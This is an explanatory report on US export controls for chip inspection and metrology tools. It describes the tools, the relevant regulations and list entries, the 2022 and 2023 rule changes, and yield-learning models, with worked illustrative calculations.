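# Why US export controls on chip inspection and metrology tools stayed narrow

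## What inspection and metrology tools do, and how US export rules reach them

Chip factories use inspection and metrology tools to check their work. Inspection tools look for defects, such as particles, breaks and missing features, on a wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory builds chips) or on a mask (the plate that holds a circuit pattern for printing). Metrology tools measure dimensions, film thickness, wafer shape or alignment to check that a process step stayed within its limits. The industry calls the two together process control, and the leading supplier is KLA, an American company.

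In October 2022 the United States imposed broad restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Over the next two years its control lists came to cover many of the machines that deposit and etch material, but they left out almost all inspection and metrology tools until December 2024. Whether that gap was a mistake or a sensible limit depends on whether a technical threshold can single out the advanced tools, whether other suppliers could replace the American ones, and whether restrictions on particular buyers can substitute for restrictions on tools. Judging this requires some knowledge of what the machines do and which rules apply to a given sale.

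### From blank wafer to etched layer

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it deposits a thin film on the wafer, prints a pattern over the film with light, and etches away the film that the pattern leaves exposed. An advanced chip often takes hundreds of these cycles (Fuller 2023). Process control tools are used between the steps. They produce only information and don't change the wafer, so the simplest way to tell them apart is by their inputs and outputs.

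| Tool type | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpatterned wafer inspection | A blank or film-coated wafer | A map of particles and surface flaws |
| Patterned wafer inspection | A wafer with circuit patterns on it | Coordinates of suspected defects |
| Mask inspection | A mask | Flaws and dirt in the master pattern |
| Electron-beam review | A wafer, plus the coordinates from an inspection tool | Close-up images of the defects, sorted by type |
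| Overlay metrology | A wafer with at least two patterned layers | The offset between the layers, in nanometres |
| Film metrology | A wafer with a film on it | Thickness, and often stress and optical properties |
| Critical-dimension metrology | A wafer with printed or etched features | Widths, heights, depths and wall angles |

An unpatterned wafer inspection tool checks new, blank wafers by sweeping a laser across them. Any particle or scratch scatters light into a detector, and the factory rejects the wafer if the count is too high. Engineers also use this tool to test other machines. They scan a clean blank wafer, run it through a deposition chamber and scan it again, and any new particles most likely came from the chamber. KLA's product catalogue, *Defect Inspection and Review*, lists this kind of testing, called tool qualification, among the uses of the company's Surfscan line.

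Next, a film metrology tool measures the film's thickness. It reflects light of many wavelengths off the surface at an angle, records how the reflection changes the light's polarisation, and calculates the thickness from that change. KLA's companion catalogue, *Metrology*, advertises a film tool for 2 nm logic chips with a precision finer than one angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre. If the film is too thick or too thin, engineers adjust the deposition recipe or take the chamber out of service. Films also pull on the wafer and bend it slightly, which would cause errors in the next printing step. KLA sells a separate tool that maps the bend, and says a factory can use the map to rework the wafer, recalibrate the machine that caused the problem, or send the data to the printing machine so that it can compensate.

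The factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and the printing machine, called a scanner, projects the mask's pattern onto it. A flaw in the mask would repeat across the whole wafer, so the mask goes through its own inspection first. KLA's *2025 Letter to Stockholders* describes mask inspection both when the mask maker ships a mask and when the chip factory receives it.

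Each new pattern on a chip has to line up with the earlier layer. In *Litho World & Commerce*, Graphien (2023), a pseudonymous writer with decades in the chip industry, distinguishes alignment from overlay, which outsiders tend to confuse. In alignment, the scanner finds the position of the earlier layer and then exposes the new image over it. Overlay is how accurately the two layers line up afterwards, and a separate metrology tool measures it. The tolerance is in single-digit nanometres.

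When the factory measures overlay error, the pattern exists only in the photoresist, so it can still be redone. If the error is acceptable, the factory goes on to etch. If it is too large, the factory strips the resist, applies a fresh coat and prints again, with corrections based on the measured error. Such rework gives the best possible result, according to Graphien, but it uses scanner time. A factory that reworked 30% of its wafers would need about 30% more scanners. Measuring more often is also expensive, because overlay tools cost tens of millions of dollars each. Factories therefore limit both rework and measurement.

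After etching makes the pattern permanent, a critical-dimension tool checks whether lines and holes have the right size and shape. The optical version shines light on a repeating structure and fits the reflected spectrum to a computer model of that structure, which gives measurements such as the line width and the angle of the side walls. Deep, narrow holes in memory chips are hard to measure this way, and KLA offers an X-ray tool for them. Before such tools existed, engineers got the same information by cutting a wafer open, which was slow and destroyed the wafer.

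Finally, the patterned wafer inspection tool looks for defects. It commonly compares neighbouring chips on a wafer, which should be identical, and flags any spot where they differ. Many of these differences are harmless variations in colour or texture, which engineers call nuisance defects, and much of a modern tool's software filters them out. The coordinates of the remaining spots go to an electron-beam review tool, which photographs each site at high magnification and sorts the images by defect type. Engineers then look for the source. If one kind of defect appears only on wafers that passed through a particular etch chamber, they stop that chamber and clean or repair it before it spoils more wafers.

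Chipmakers use inspection and metrology tools to raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. They do this gradually by finding and removing the causes of defects, a process called yield learning.

### Why light scans whole wafers and electrons sample them

Inspection tools can find defects with light or electrons, and each method has a weakness. An optical tool is fast because it lights up a patch of the wafer and records many points at once. But the defects that matter on the newest chips are far smaller than the wavelength of the light. The tool can still detect many of them because they disturb the reflected light, but it can't show what they are. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam Inspection Proves Essential for Advanced Nodes*, a trade-press survey, reports that below about 5 nm the signal from such defects becomes too faint in many cases, particularly in complex stacks of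 materials.

An electron beam can resolve details about a nanometre across. It can also find electrical faults, because a broken connection charges differently from an intact one and looks lighter or darker in the image, an effect called voltage contrast. But a single beam scans the wafer point by point, so inspecting a whole wafer is slow.

The arithmetic is short. A 300 mm wafer has a radius of 15 cm:

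- Area: π × (15 cm)² ≈ 707 cm²
- Pixels, at 10 nm (10⁻⁶ cm) on a side: 707 ÷ 10⁻¹² ≈ 7.07 × 10¹⁴
- Time, at 100 million pixels a second: 7.07 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁸ ≈ 7.07 million seconds, or about 82 days

The speed of 100 million pixels a second is illustrative, not any product's specification. Dellemann, Kemen and colleagues did the same calculation at 20 million pixels a second in *Advances in Multi-Beam SEM Technology for High-Throughput Defect Inspection* (2015) and got about 13 months, which is consistent with the estimate here.

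Michael Yu of PDF Solutions, a chip-data company, told Semiconductor Engineering that leading factories allow a little less than two hours for a check between steps. In two hours, a beam running at the illustrative speed covers about 0.7 cm², or a thousandth of the wafer.

Trade articles often give much shorter times for a full scan, probably because they assume coarser pixels. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam Inspection Makes Inroads*, an older piece, gives a time of hours if not days. With pixels 50 nm on a side, the wafer has 25 times fewer of them and the scan takes a little over three days instead of 82. At 100 nm, it takes about 20 hours. But coarser pixels miss the smallest defects, which are the reason for using electrons in the first place. The same article put electron-beam inspection at a thousand or more times slower than optical.

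Making a single beam faster is difficult. Electrons repel one another, so a stronger beam blurs. A higher energy gives a clearer signal but can damage the structures under inspection, and insulating surfaces collect charge, which distorts the image. Toolmakers have therefore turned to using many weak beams in parallel. One such machine, ASML's eScan 1100, has 25 beams and up to 15 times the throughput of a single-beam tool, according to its product page (*HMI eScan 1100*). The first customer installation was in April 2022 (ASML, 2022).

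Even a fifteenfold speedup does not make a full scan at fine resolution practical. It would cut the illustrative single beam's time from 82 days to about five and a half, so a two-hour slot would cover about 1.5% of the wafer. An experimental microscope that Dellemann and colleagues described in 2015, with 91 beams and a top speed of 1.82 billion pixels a second, would need about four and a half days to scan the whole wafer.

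Factories therefore combine optical and electron-beam tools. Optical tools scan whole production wafers and flag suspicious sites, and electron beams examine those sites, plus a few areas where engineers expect trouble. PDF Solutions, for instance, uses the chip's design files to steer the beam to the riskiest patterns and skip the rest. Electron-beam inspection was mostly a laboratory method, but multi-beam machines have enlarged the sample enough for some factories to use it on critical layers during normal production. For export policy, this means the two kinds of tool are more complements than substitutes. A factory with only electron beams would leave nearly all of each wafer unexamined, while one with only optical tools could locate many of its defects but often couldn't identify them.

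### The companies

KLA, based in Milpitas, California, sells almost every type of tool in the table above. Its revenue was $12.2 billion in the year to June 2025, and KLA attributed 90% of it to semiconductor process control. The rest came mostly from equipment for circuit boards and deposition and etch machines for specialised chips. KLA's *Annual report* (2026) describes the same mix of businesses a year later.

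The company names five main competitors. Applied Materials, also American, is best known for deposition and etch machines but also makes electron-beam inspection and review tools. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, sells optical metrology tools as YieldStar and electron-beam tools as HMI. ASML's *NXE3400 metrology* presents both. Hitachi High-Tech of Japan specialises in electron microscopes that measure critical dimensions. Onto Innovation is a smaller American maker of optical metrology and inspection tools. Lasertec, another Japanese company, concentrates on masks, including those for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest way of printing circuits.

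### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the export controls on chipmaking equipment. An exporter has to establish what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Any one of these can trigger a licence requirement.

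The Commerce Control List classifies items under entries, each with a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The list has ten broad categories, each with five product groups, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* page. In the code 3B993, which dates from December 2024, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for test, inspection and production equipment, and the remaining digits for the particular entry.

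A list-based control requires a licence based on what an item is and where it is going. A listed item does not automatically need a licence for China, because each entry has its own reasons for control, which apply only to some countries. Items that fall under no entry are labelled EAR99. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they need no licence in most situations, but may need one for a restricted buyer, use or destination.

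An end-use control requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, even an ordinary one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued in October, introduced the most important such control for this topic, along with new list entries for chips and equipment. The control is now section 744.23 of the regulations, Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It applies "in addition to" the list when the exporter has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. Advanced-node chips are logic chips at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors (which rise above the surface instead of lying flat), and specified classes of memory.

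The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence because BIS considers them a risk to national security or foreign policy. It also helps with a practical problem in section 744.23, which is that an exporter may not know what goes on inside a Chinese factory. Companies asked the government to identify the factories that make advanced-node chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the equipment rule of December 2024, presents the Entity List additions of the same day as a response. The rule also added eight "red flags", warning signs in a transaction that an exporter has to look into, because BIS did not regard the list of names as complete.

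The three instruments described so far concern goods that US law already covers, chiefly goods that are in the United States or come from it. Foreign direct product rules extend US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Each rule covers a specific combination of items, destinations, buyers or uses, so a foreign-made tool is not under US control merely because American software was used to design it. The December 2024 rule created new rules of this kind for chipmaking equipment, which also reach foreign tools containing components, such as chips, that nobody could have produced without US technology. The related de minimis rule covers foreign-made goods whose share of US-origin content exceeds a set level.

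Limits on US persons apply to people and companies rather than goods. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and firms have needed a licence for activities that support the development or production of advanced-node chips in China, typically installing and servicing machines. They can need one even when the equipment is foreign and outside the regulations. Fuller considers this one of the changes that most broadened the 2022 controls, because it applied to a level of technology across all of China rather than to a set of named firms.

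The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the equipment controls and extended them to more machines in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and did so again in its December 2024 rule. In the 2024 rule, BIS said its general approach was to affect the production of advanced-node chips "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains", and conceded that controls calibrated in this way tend to be more complex than broad ones. That general approach is a documented reason for keeping the whole system narrow, but BIS's statement of it does not mention inspection or metrology, so applying it to those tools in particular is an inference.

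### One tool, two factories

KLA's Puma 9650 is an optical tool for inspecting patterned wafers, used for logic and memory chips at 28 nm and above. Suppose that two factories in the same Chinese city each want to buy one, and that no list entry requires a licence for sending it to China. Factory A makes 28 nm microcontrollers with flat transistors, is not on the Entity List and has no military role, so KLA can ship the tool there without a licence. Factory B makes 14 nm processors. If KLA knows that the tool will be used in production there, section 744.23 requires a licence.

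Small changes to the facts bring in the other instruments:

- BIS puts Factory A's owner on the Entity List. The shipment to Factory A now needs a licence too, even though the factory makes only older chips.
- A Japanese company builds a comparable tool in Japan and sells it to Factory B. US law reaches the sale only if a foreign direct product rule covers that combination of tool, destination and buyer, or if the tool contains enough US content.
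- US law does not reach the Japanese tool. An American engineer on Factory B's payroll may still need a licence to help install it.

One company can own both older and advanced factories. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has many older plants and an advanced one in Shanghai. It has been on the Entity List since before the 2022 rules, so whether it can buy a machine usually depends on whether BIS will grant a licence, and that depends heavily on which plant the machine is for. Fuller reports that SMIC ordered equipment nominally for its older plants that could plausibly have been useful only in the advanced one.

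## What the control lists covered in 2022 and 2023

The Puma example assumed that no list entry required a licence for the tool. In 2022 and 2023, this was true of almost every inspection and metrology tool that an American company could sell to China. But only the lists were narrow. From October 2022, the end-use control required a licence for any tool under US jurisdiction, listed or not, if the seller knew it was going to a factory that made advanced-node chips. The lists determined whether a tool also needed a licence for other factories in China.

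### October 2022: eleven kinds of deposition tool

The October 2022 rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security created a new entry for chipmaking equipment, 3B090. It had a single paragraph, on deposition equipment, with eleven numbered items. It named no etch, inspection or metrology tools at all. At first, then, inspection was not an odd gap in a broad list, because BIS had singled out deposition and added nothing else. (An older entry, 3B001, already covered some other machines, including EUV scanners.)

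The eleven items concern the metal parts of a chip, mainly the contacts and the lowest wires, which carry current to the transistors. BIS explained a year later that these are the smallest wires on the chip and that shrinking them had created a bottleneck for transistor performance. The descriptions are very specific:

- Item a.2 covered tools that fill a gap with cobalt or tungsten from the bottom up and leave no void or seam larger than 3 nm.
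- Item a.3 covered tools that make a metal contact inside one chamber, using a tungsten compound on a wafer held between 100 and 500 °C and a plasma containing hydrogen.
- Item a.11 covered tools that fill openings narrower than 40 nm, and more than five times as deep as they are wide, without leaving any void.

A tool on this list needed a licence for any buyer in China, and BIS applied a presumption of denial. It reviewed applications case by case if the factory's owner had its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries. Listing also extended the limits on US persons, who needed a licence to ship or service a foreign-made tool in China if the tool met the description in 3B090, whatever chips the factory made. For unlisted tools, whether they needed a licence depended on the factory's chips.

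BIS expected the new entry to bring in about 50 licence applications a year. It expected 25 from the end-use controls on chip factories and toolmakers, and 1,600 from the new controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

Etch tools stayed in entry 3B991, as did mask-inspection tools with a resolution of 0.25 micrometres or finer. This entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which at the time required a licence for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea but not to China.

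BIS did not explain in the rule why it chose deposition. It cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions, used a legal procedure that skipped advance public comment, and asked for views on the scope of the list afterwards. The first list may have been short because BIS wrote it quickly, but BIS did not say so.

### October 2023: etch returns to the list

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security abolished 3B090 and moved most of its contents into 3B001, next to similar equipment. It also extended the licence requirement to the other countries under a US arms embargo. The new list was much longer and took effect on 17 November 2023.

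Deposition now had sixteen numbered entries, 3B001.d.1 to d.16. Most specify a particular metal, film or structure. For example, one entry is for ruthenium layers, another is for carbon films more than 100 nm thick that serve as a stencil for etching, and another is for insulating material in gaps of less than 25 nm between metal lines. A few describe the machine instead, such as d.9, which covers certain tools that carry wafers on a rotating platform.

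Etch came back with four entries under 3B001.c:

- Dry etch tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, and do so in all directions.
- Dry etch tools that cut features more than 30 times as deep as they are wide into insulating material, with pulsed power and gas valves that switch in under 0.3 seconds.
- Directional dry etch tools with the same power supply and valves, plus a wafer holder that has at least twenty separately controlled temperature elements.
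- Wet chemical tools that meet the same 100-to-1 ratio for silicon-germanium.

The ratio matters for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. To make them, a factory has to etch sideways, removing one material while leaving the adjacent one intact.

In 2015, after assessing foreign supply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the licensing of directional plasma etch tools. BIS said in 2023 that it had removed the earlier control because such tools were available from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export lists and that does not include China. It justified the new etch entries on the grounds that only Wassenaar members could supply the "atomically precise" tools it now described. BIS published no finding about the foreign supply of wafer inspection tools in either rule.

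The table counts the new entries that required a licence for any buyer in China.

| Kind of tool | October 2022 | October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposition | 11 (3B090.a.1 to a.11) | 16 (3B001.d.1 to d.16) |
| Etch | None | 4 (3B001.c) |
| Inspection | None | 1, for EUV masks and mask blanks (3B002.c) |
| Metrology | None | None |

Counting entries is a crude measure because one broad entry could affect more sales than sixteen narrow ones, but the single inspection entry was not broad.

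The rule had no entry for metrology tools, although it used overlay, a metrology result, to identify advanced scanners. BIS added controls on DUV scanners that could print features of 45 nm or less and had an overlay of 2.4 nm or better, measured between two layers that the same machine had printed. Suppliers could still sell, without a licence, tools that measure overlay to a Chinese factory that made only older chips.

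### An inspection entry for masks that China had little use for

Before October 2023, 3B002 covered only equipment for the electrical testing of microwave transistors and microwave chips. BIS had to add the word "inspection" to the heading when it inserted a new paragraph c, which covers inspection equipment designed for EUV mask blanks or EUV patterned masks. (A blank is a coated plate that has no circuit pattern yet.) Coverage under paragraph c depends on what the tool is designed to inspect, with no threshold for resolution, sensitivity or speed.

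BIS justified this entry by saying that inspection tools increase production by "optimizing processes and improving quality and yields", and that the advanced nodes made possible by EUV need specialised versions. The first reason applies equally to wafer inspection. BIS therefore knew in 2023 that inspection raises yield, but it still limited the control to tools for inspecting EUV masks. Its explanation of the list changes includes no reason for leaving out other inspection tools.

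The entry had little effect on China at the time, because China's factories had no EUV scanners. ASML, the only company that sells them, had never been able to ship one there, and the US list already covered any scanner with a light-source wavelength shorter than 193 nm. EUV masks reflect light from a stack of molybdenum and silicon layers, while the DUV masks that China's factories used let light pass through. A tool designed for EUV masks is useful mainly to companies that print with EUV and their mask suppliers. China's most advanced production lines printed with DUV, and the tools for inspecting DUV masks stayed under the anti-terrorism entry 3B991.

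The new control could still have slowed Chinese research on a home-grown EUV scanner, and it would have mattered immediately if a factory had obtained such a scanner. But it did not block anything that a Chinese production line needed in 2023. The same rule added entries for machines that coat EUV masks, the thin membranes that keep dust off the masks, the equipment that makes those membranes, and machines that apply and develop EUV photoresist. It is fairly safe to infer from these entries that 3B002.c was part of a control on EUV rather than a first step towards controlling inspection.

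### The older entry for wafer inspection

The US control list covered some wafer inspection equipment in entry 3B992. According to Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, a technology distributor's copy of the list, paragraph b.1 covers "stored program controlled" equipment that uses optical images and pattern comparison to automatically detect defects or contaminants of 0.6 micrometres or less on processed wafers. "Stored program controlled" is an old term for machines that run on software. The description fits patterned wafer inspection tools that compare neighbouring chips well.

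The threshold of 0.6 micrometres (600 nm) has no lower limit, so a tool that can find nothing smaller than 500 nm falls under the same paragraph as one that finds defects of 20 nm. The entry therefore covers both the newest optical tools and machines that are decades old. It did not restrict exports of either to China, because 3B992, like 3B991, carries only anti-terrorism controls. In 2023 BIS confirmed that both entries "remain uncontrolled to China generally", apart from sales for the restricted end uses.

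3B992 covers metrology less extensively. Paragraph b.2 covers tools that measure line width with a resolution of 1 micrometre or finer, some instruments that measure flatness, and equipment for measuring the oxygen or carbon content of semiconductor material. It does not mention overlay or film thickness.

The next table compares the seven tool types from the previous section with the control lists at the end of 2023. It is based on the wording of the list entries, but exporters normally classify their own products, so a particular machine may be classified differently.

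| Tool type | Closest entry | Licence for every buyer in China? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpatterned wafer inspection | None that clearly fits, since 3B992.b.1 requires pattern comparison | No |
| Patterned wafer inspection | 3B992.b.1 | No |
| Mask inspection | 3B002.c for EUV masks, 3B991.b.2.e for many others | Only for EUV masks |
| Electron-beam review | 3B992.b.1, if built for automatic pattern inspection | No |
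| Overlay metrology | None that names it | No |
| Film metrology | None that names it | No |
| Critical-dimension metrology | 3B992.b.2.b, for line width | No |

The entry probably dates from the Cold War, when the United States and its allies agreed their restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom. The wording of the neighbouring entry, 3B991, supports this date, since it still exempts some mask-making equipment that was on the market before 1 January 1980 and refers to "unembargoed" circuits. The threshold of 0.6 micrometres also fits, because finding defects of that size automatically would have been demanding around 1990, when leading chips had features of about a micrometre.

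How the entry lost its force can also only be inferred. CoCom ended in 1994 and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it. As the allies loosened their common list, BIS often moved the equipment they dropped to a US-only anti-terrorism entry. It moved some older lithography machines from 3B001 to 3B991, and may well have moved wafer inspection tools to 3B992 in the same way.

### The reasons BIS gave

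In the 2023 rule, BIS said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation through "the narrowest possible restrictions of sensitive technologies" while interfering with ordinary trade as little as it could. Its test for individual tools was whether they had any use besides making advanced-node logic chips. It said that, with limited exceptions, the equipment it was adding had none.

The comments that companies sent in about the 2022 list show how BIS used this test:

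- One item in 3B090 covered tools that put a cobalt layer of 10 nm or less on top of metal wiring. A commenter objected that factories had used such equipment for more than a decade to make older chips, for example at 65 nm. BIS agreed and dropped the item.
- Another item covered tools that could fill gaps with tungsten. A commenter pointed out that factories had deposited tungsten in this general way for more than two decades, at 90 nm and above. BIS narrowed the item to a selective form of the process.
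- In many entries BIS replaced "capable of" with "designed for" or similar words, because the old phrase could catch machines that made older chips.

A commenter made the same objection to the item on filling narrow openings, but BIS kept a reworded version of it.

These decisions are the best documentary evidence on why the lists were narrow, but they all concern deposition. Many wafer inspection tools would presumably have failed the same test, because factories use them for older chips too, and it is reasonable to infer that BIS left them out for this reason. Factories also etch every kind of chip, but BIS dealt with that by writing thresholds that separated the advanced etch tools from the rest, which weakens the inference. It did not try anything similar for wafer inspection until December 2024, with entries 3B993 and 3B994, and neither of the earlier rules explains the delay.

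### Unlisted tools under the end-use controls

BIS also applied a presumption of denial to licence applications under the end-use control on advanced factories. In 2023 it eased this policy for cases where a foreign product outside US control could do the same job. KLA halted some shipments to China in October 2022 even though the new list named none of its inspection or metrology tools.

One comment on the 2022 rule asked BIS to separate two kinds of test equipment. The commenter thought that equipment used during production to check that deposition, lithography and other steps are working "does warrant control", but that equipment used to check finished chips before shipment does not. BIS accepted the distinction but put it into the end-use control, by exempting testing and packaging steps that do not change the chip's technology level. Equipment that monitors production steps stayed within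 the end-use control, and BIS did not add it to the control list.

Even the old anti-terrorism entry, 3B992, had some effect in China. If a seller knew that a Chinese chip factory would use a tool but not whether the factory made advanced-node chips, it needed a licence for any tool listed in group 3B, which includes 3B992. It did not need one for an unlisted (EAR99) tool. So to ship a Puma to Factory A without a licence, KLA had to establish that the factory made only older chips.

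BIS also used 3B992 in a control on Chinese toolmakers. From October 2022 an American supplier needed a licence to send parts to China if it knew they would be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment, including 3B992 inspection tools. The control first covered even EAR99 parts, which are not on the control list. In 2023 BIS limited it to listed parts and to customers headquartered in China or another embargoed destination.

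As a result, KLA could sell a finished inspection tool to a 28 nm factory without a licence, while a supplier of listed components needed one to help a Chinese company build a rival tool. A commenter called this kind of difference inconsistent. BIS disagreed and said it wanted to stop China from developing its own equipment, because such equipment would undermine the controls on advanced factories. It added that some equipment in the anti-terrorism entries might be "node-agnostic", meaning factories can use it for both old and new chips.

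## The case for tighter controls: these tools set the pace of yield improvement

People who want tighter controls think the 2022 and 2023 control lists left out the tools that determine how fast a factory improves its yield. Fuller set out the basis for this view in 2023, writing that inspection and metrology machines are critical to high yields, so losing access to good ones has "severe implications for overall production efficiency". A factory without them can still deposit, print and etch, but takes much longer to find out why its chips fail.

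Fuller also explained why such a factory would struggle to replace the machines. Chipmakers are wary of unproven suppliers because a poor tool lowers their yield. The technical barriers are among the highest in the industry, and in 2023 Chinese toolmakers could do little beyond simple jobs such as checking blank wafers. KLA's advantage also grows with use, because it collects data from its machines in advanced factories and uses it to make them more precise.

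Fuller mainly complained about loose licensing, but others wanted limits on the tools themselves. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put metrology equipment sixth on a long list of items that the United States and its allies should limit. McGuire, who had worked on export controls at the White House, went further in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), telling a House subcommittee that the United States needed country-wide restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production. These restrictions would cover the better inspection and metrology tools.

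Tighter controls could slow China's factories even if these tools aren't indispensable. A factory with poor tools still improves its yield, but more slowly, and for a large chip even a modest delay means far fewer working chips. China's factories also print their advanced chips in a way that needs more measurement than usual.

### The yield-learning loop

A factory that starts a new process loses most of its chips at first. Engineers raise the yield by repeating the same six steps. In this made-up example, some of the metal lines on a chip have gaps in them:

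1. **Detect.** An optical inspection tool scans a few wafers from each batch and flags 400 suspicious spots on one of them.
2. **Review.** An electron-beam tool photographs 50 of the spots. Most turn out to be harmless.
3. **Classify.** Software and engineers sort the real defects by type. Twelve are gaps in metal lines and three are stray particles.
4. **Find the cause.** Engineers scan wafers before and after each step to see where the gaps first appear, then check whether the affected wafers went through the same machine. The trail leads to one cleaning tank.
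5. **Correct.** They change the chemical mix in the tank.
6. **Check again.** They scan new wafers. If the gaps have gone, they move on to the next most common defect, and if not, they go back to step 4.

Each turn of the loop removes only some of the defects. A factory that gets rid of a fifth of its remaining defects per turn needs about ten turns to cut them to a tenth of their original number. That takes ten months if each turn lasts a month, and twenty if each lasts two. A better tool can shorten the turn, for example by flagging fewer harmless spots, or find defects that a weaker one would miss.

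A factory learns its yield from the electrical test at the end of production, which catches most bad chips. But an advanced chip takes months to make, and a failed test often doesn't show which of several hundred steps went wrong. Suppose 600 wafers a day pass through a step with ten etch chambers, and one chamber starts to shed particles. An inspection the next day limits the damage to about 60 wafers. If the problem shows up only at the final test six weeks later, about 2,500 wafers will have gone through the bad chamber.

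Toolmakers describe the same mechanism. According to Applied Materials, engineers already inspect at fewer steps than they would like because scans have become expensive, and the missing data slows the rise in yield. An export control could have a similar effect for a reason other than cost. Sutherland and Price, who work for KLA, say that extra process control raises the normal yield and shortens the time that a fault goes unnoticed. They also say that several factories sped up production while inspecting more, which they admit is counter-intuitive.

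These companies and their staff have a commercial interest in promoting their tools. Price and Sutherland, in *A fundamental truth of process control*, begin from the principle "You can't fix what you can't find". The principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help estimate how much yield a factory would lose under an export control, which would usually leave it with older or weaker tools rather than no inspection.

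### From defect density to yield

The simplest yield formula assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a chip. If a chip has an area of A square centimetres and the wafer has D such defects per square centimetre, the average chip has A × D defects. The Poisson distribution then gives the share of chips with none at all:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Take a chip of 6 cm², which is roughly the size of a large AI processor:

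- At 0.5 defects per cm², the average chip has 3 defects and the yield is exp(−3), or about 5%.
- At 0.1 defects per cm², the average chip has 0.6 defects and the yield is exp(−0.6), or about 55%.

Cutting the defects to a fifth therefore gives eleven times as many working chips. The same improvement raises the yield of a 1.4 cm² phone chip only from about 50% to 87%. Yield learning matters most for large chips, and AI processors, a main target of the US controls, are among the largest that factories make.

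Many experts consider the Poisson formula too pessimistic, according to *Test Yield Models*, an engineering reference page, because real defects cluster. A scratch may put twenty defects on one chip and leave its neighbours untouched. The usual refinement is the negative binomial formula, which *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips, uses in this form:

Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

The parameter α measures clustering, with lower values meaning more of it. With α at 2, the yield of the 6 cm² chip is 16% at the higher defect density and 59% at the lower one. That is a less than fourfold gain, compared with elevenfold under the Poisson model. Designers can reduce the loss further by including spare processor cores and switching off faulty ones. The Poisson figures therefore exaggerate how much yield a large AI chip loses to defects, especially on a process with many defects, but lowering defect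 density still brings a large gain.

Defect density tends to fall by a proportion over time instead of by a fixed amount. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.3 halvings, so a factory needs 10 months if the density halves every 3 months and 20 months if it halves every 6. Both rates are illustrative, not measurements from any factory. The table uses the Poisson formula to follow the 6 cm² chip at each rate. Each factory starts at 1 defect per cm² and stops improving when it reaches 0.1.

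| Month | Yield if defects halve every 3 months | Yield if defects halve every 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 15% | 3% |
| 10 | 55% | 15% |
| 15 | 55% | 35% |
| 20 | 55% | 55% |

If both factories process the same number of wafers, the slower one makes about half as many working chips over the 20 months. It eventually catches up, so slower learning delays a process without blocking it. The value of that delay depends on how quickly the technology advances. A leading chipmaker would probably have started a newer process by month 20, and the slower factory would be late to start raising yields on it.

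### Why printing without EUV needs more measurement

Without EUV, China's factories have to print advanced chips with DUV scanners. The best of these shine light through a film of water, a method called immersion, and can print features down to about 38 nm, according to Graphien. The finest metal lines in SMIC's newest process repeat every 32.5 nm, which is too close for a single exposure, so the factory has to build up the pattern in several rounds, a method called multipatterning.

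One way is to split the pattern between masks. The factory prints every second line, etches it, then prints the remaining lines in the spaces between. With two masks, an overlay error moves one set of lines towards the other, and the chip short-circuits if a gap closes. When one mask held all the lines, an error shifted them together and the gaps stayed the same.

The number of required alignments also grows faster than the number of exposures. A single exposure has to line up with the layer beneath. Two exposures each have to line up with that layer and with each other, which makes three alignments, and four exposures make ten. Not all of these are critical in every layer.

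Estimates of how many exposures a 7 nm chip needs vary by source and by what is counted. Before 7 nm production began, ASML's technology chief, Martin Van den Brink, told eeNews Europe that some layers would need as many as 13 passes without EUV. He was promoting ASML's EUV machines, and his figure turned out to be too high. Graphien puts the actual figure at three or four passes for a handful of critical layers, which was still the most anyone had tried with immersion scanners. For the whole process, Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV.

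Each step is another chance to lose chips. A chip works only if every layer works, so *CATCH* multiplies the yields of the layers. If, again purely for illustration, each patterning step left 99% of chips intact, 91% would survive nine steps and 71% would survive 34.

Self-aligned patterning, the other way of multipatterning, avoids part of the overlay problem. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines. The film on each side remains, leaving two lines for each one printed. Repeating the process gives four. Neighbouring lines come from the same exposure, and Graphien writes that a full set of such methods can make tight overlay control unnecessary.

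SMIC relies heavily on this method. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examines a cut-open Huawei phone chip from SMIC's newest process and concludes that SMIC used self-aligned quadruple patterning for the transistor fins and the lowest metal layer. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, needed only double patterning for the metal layers of a comparable process.

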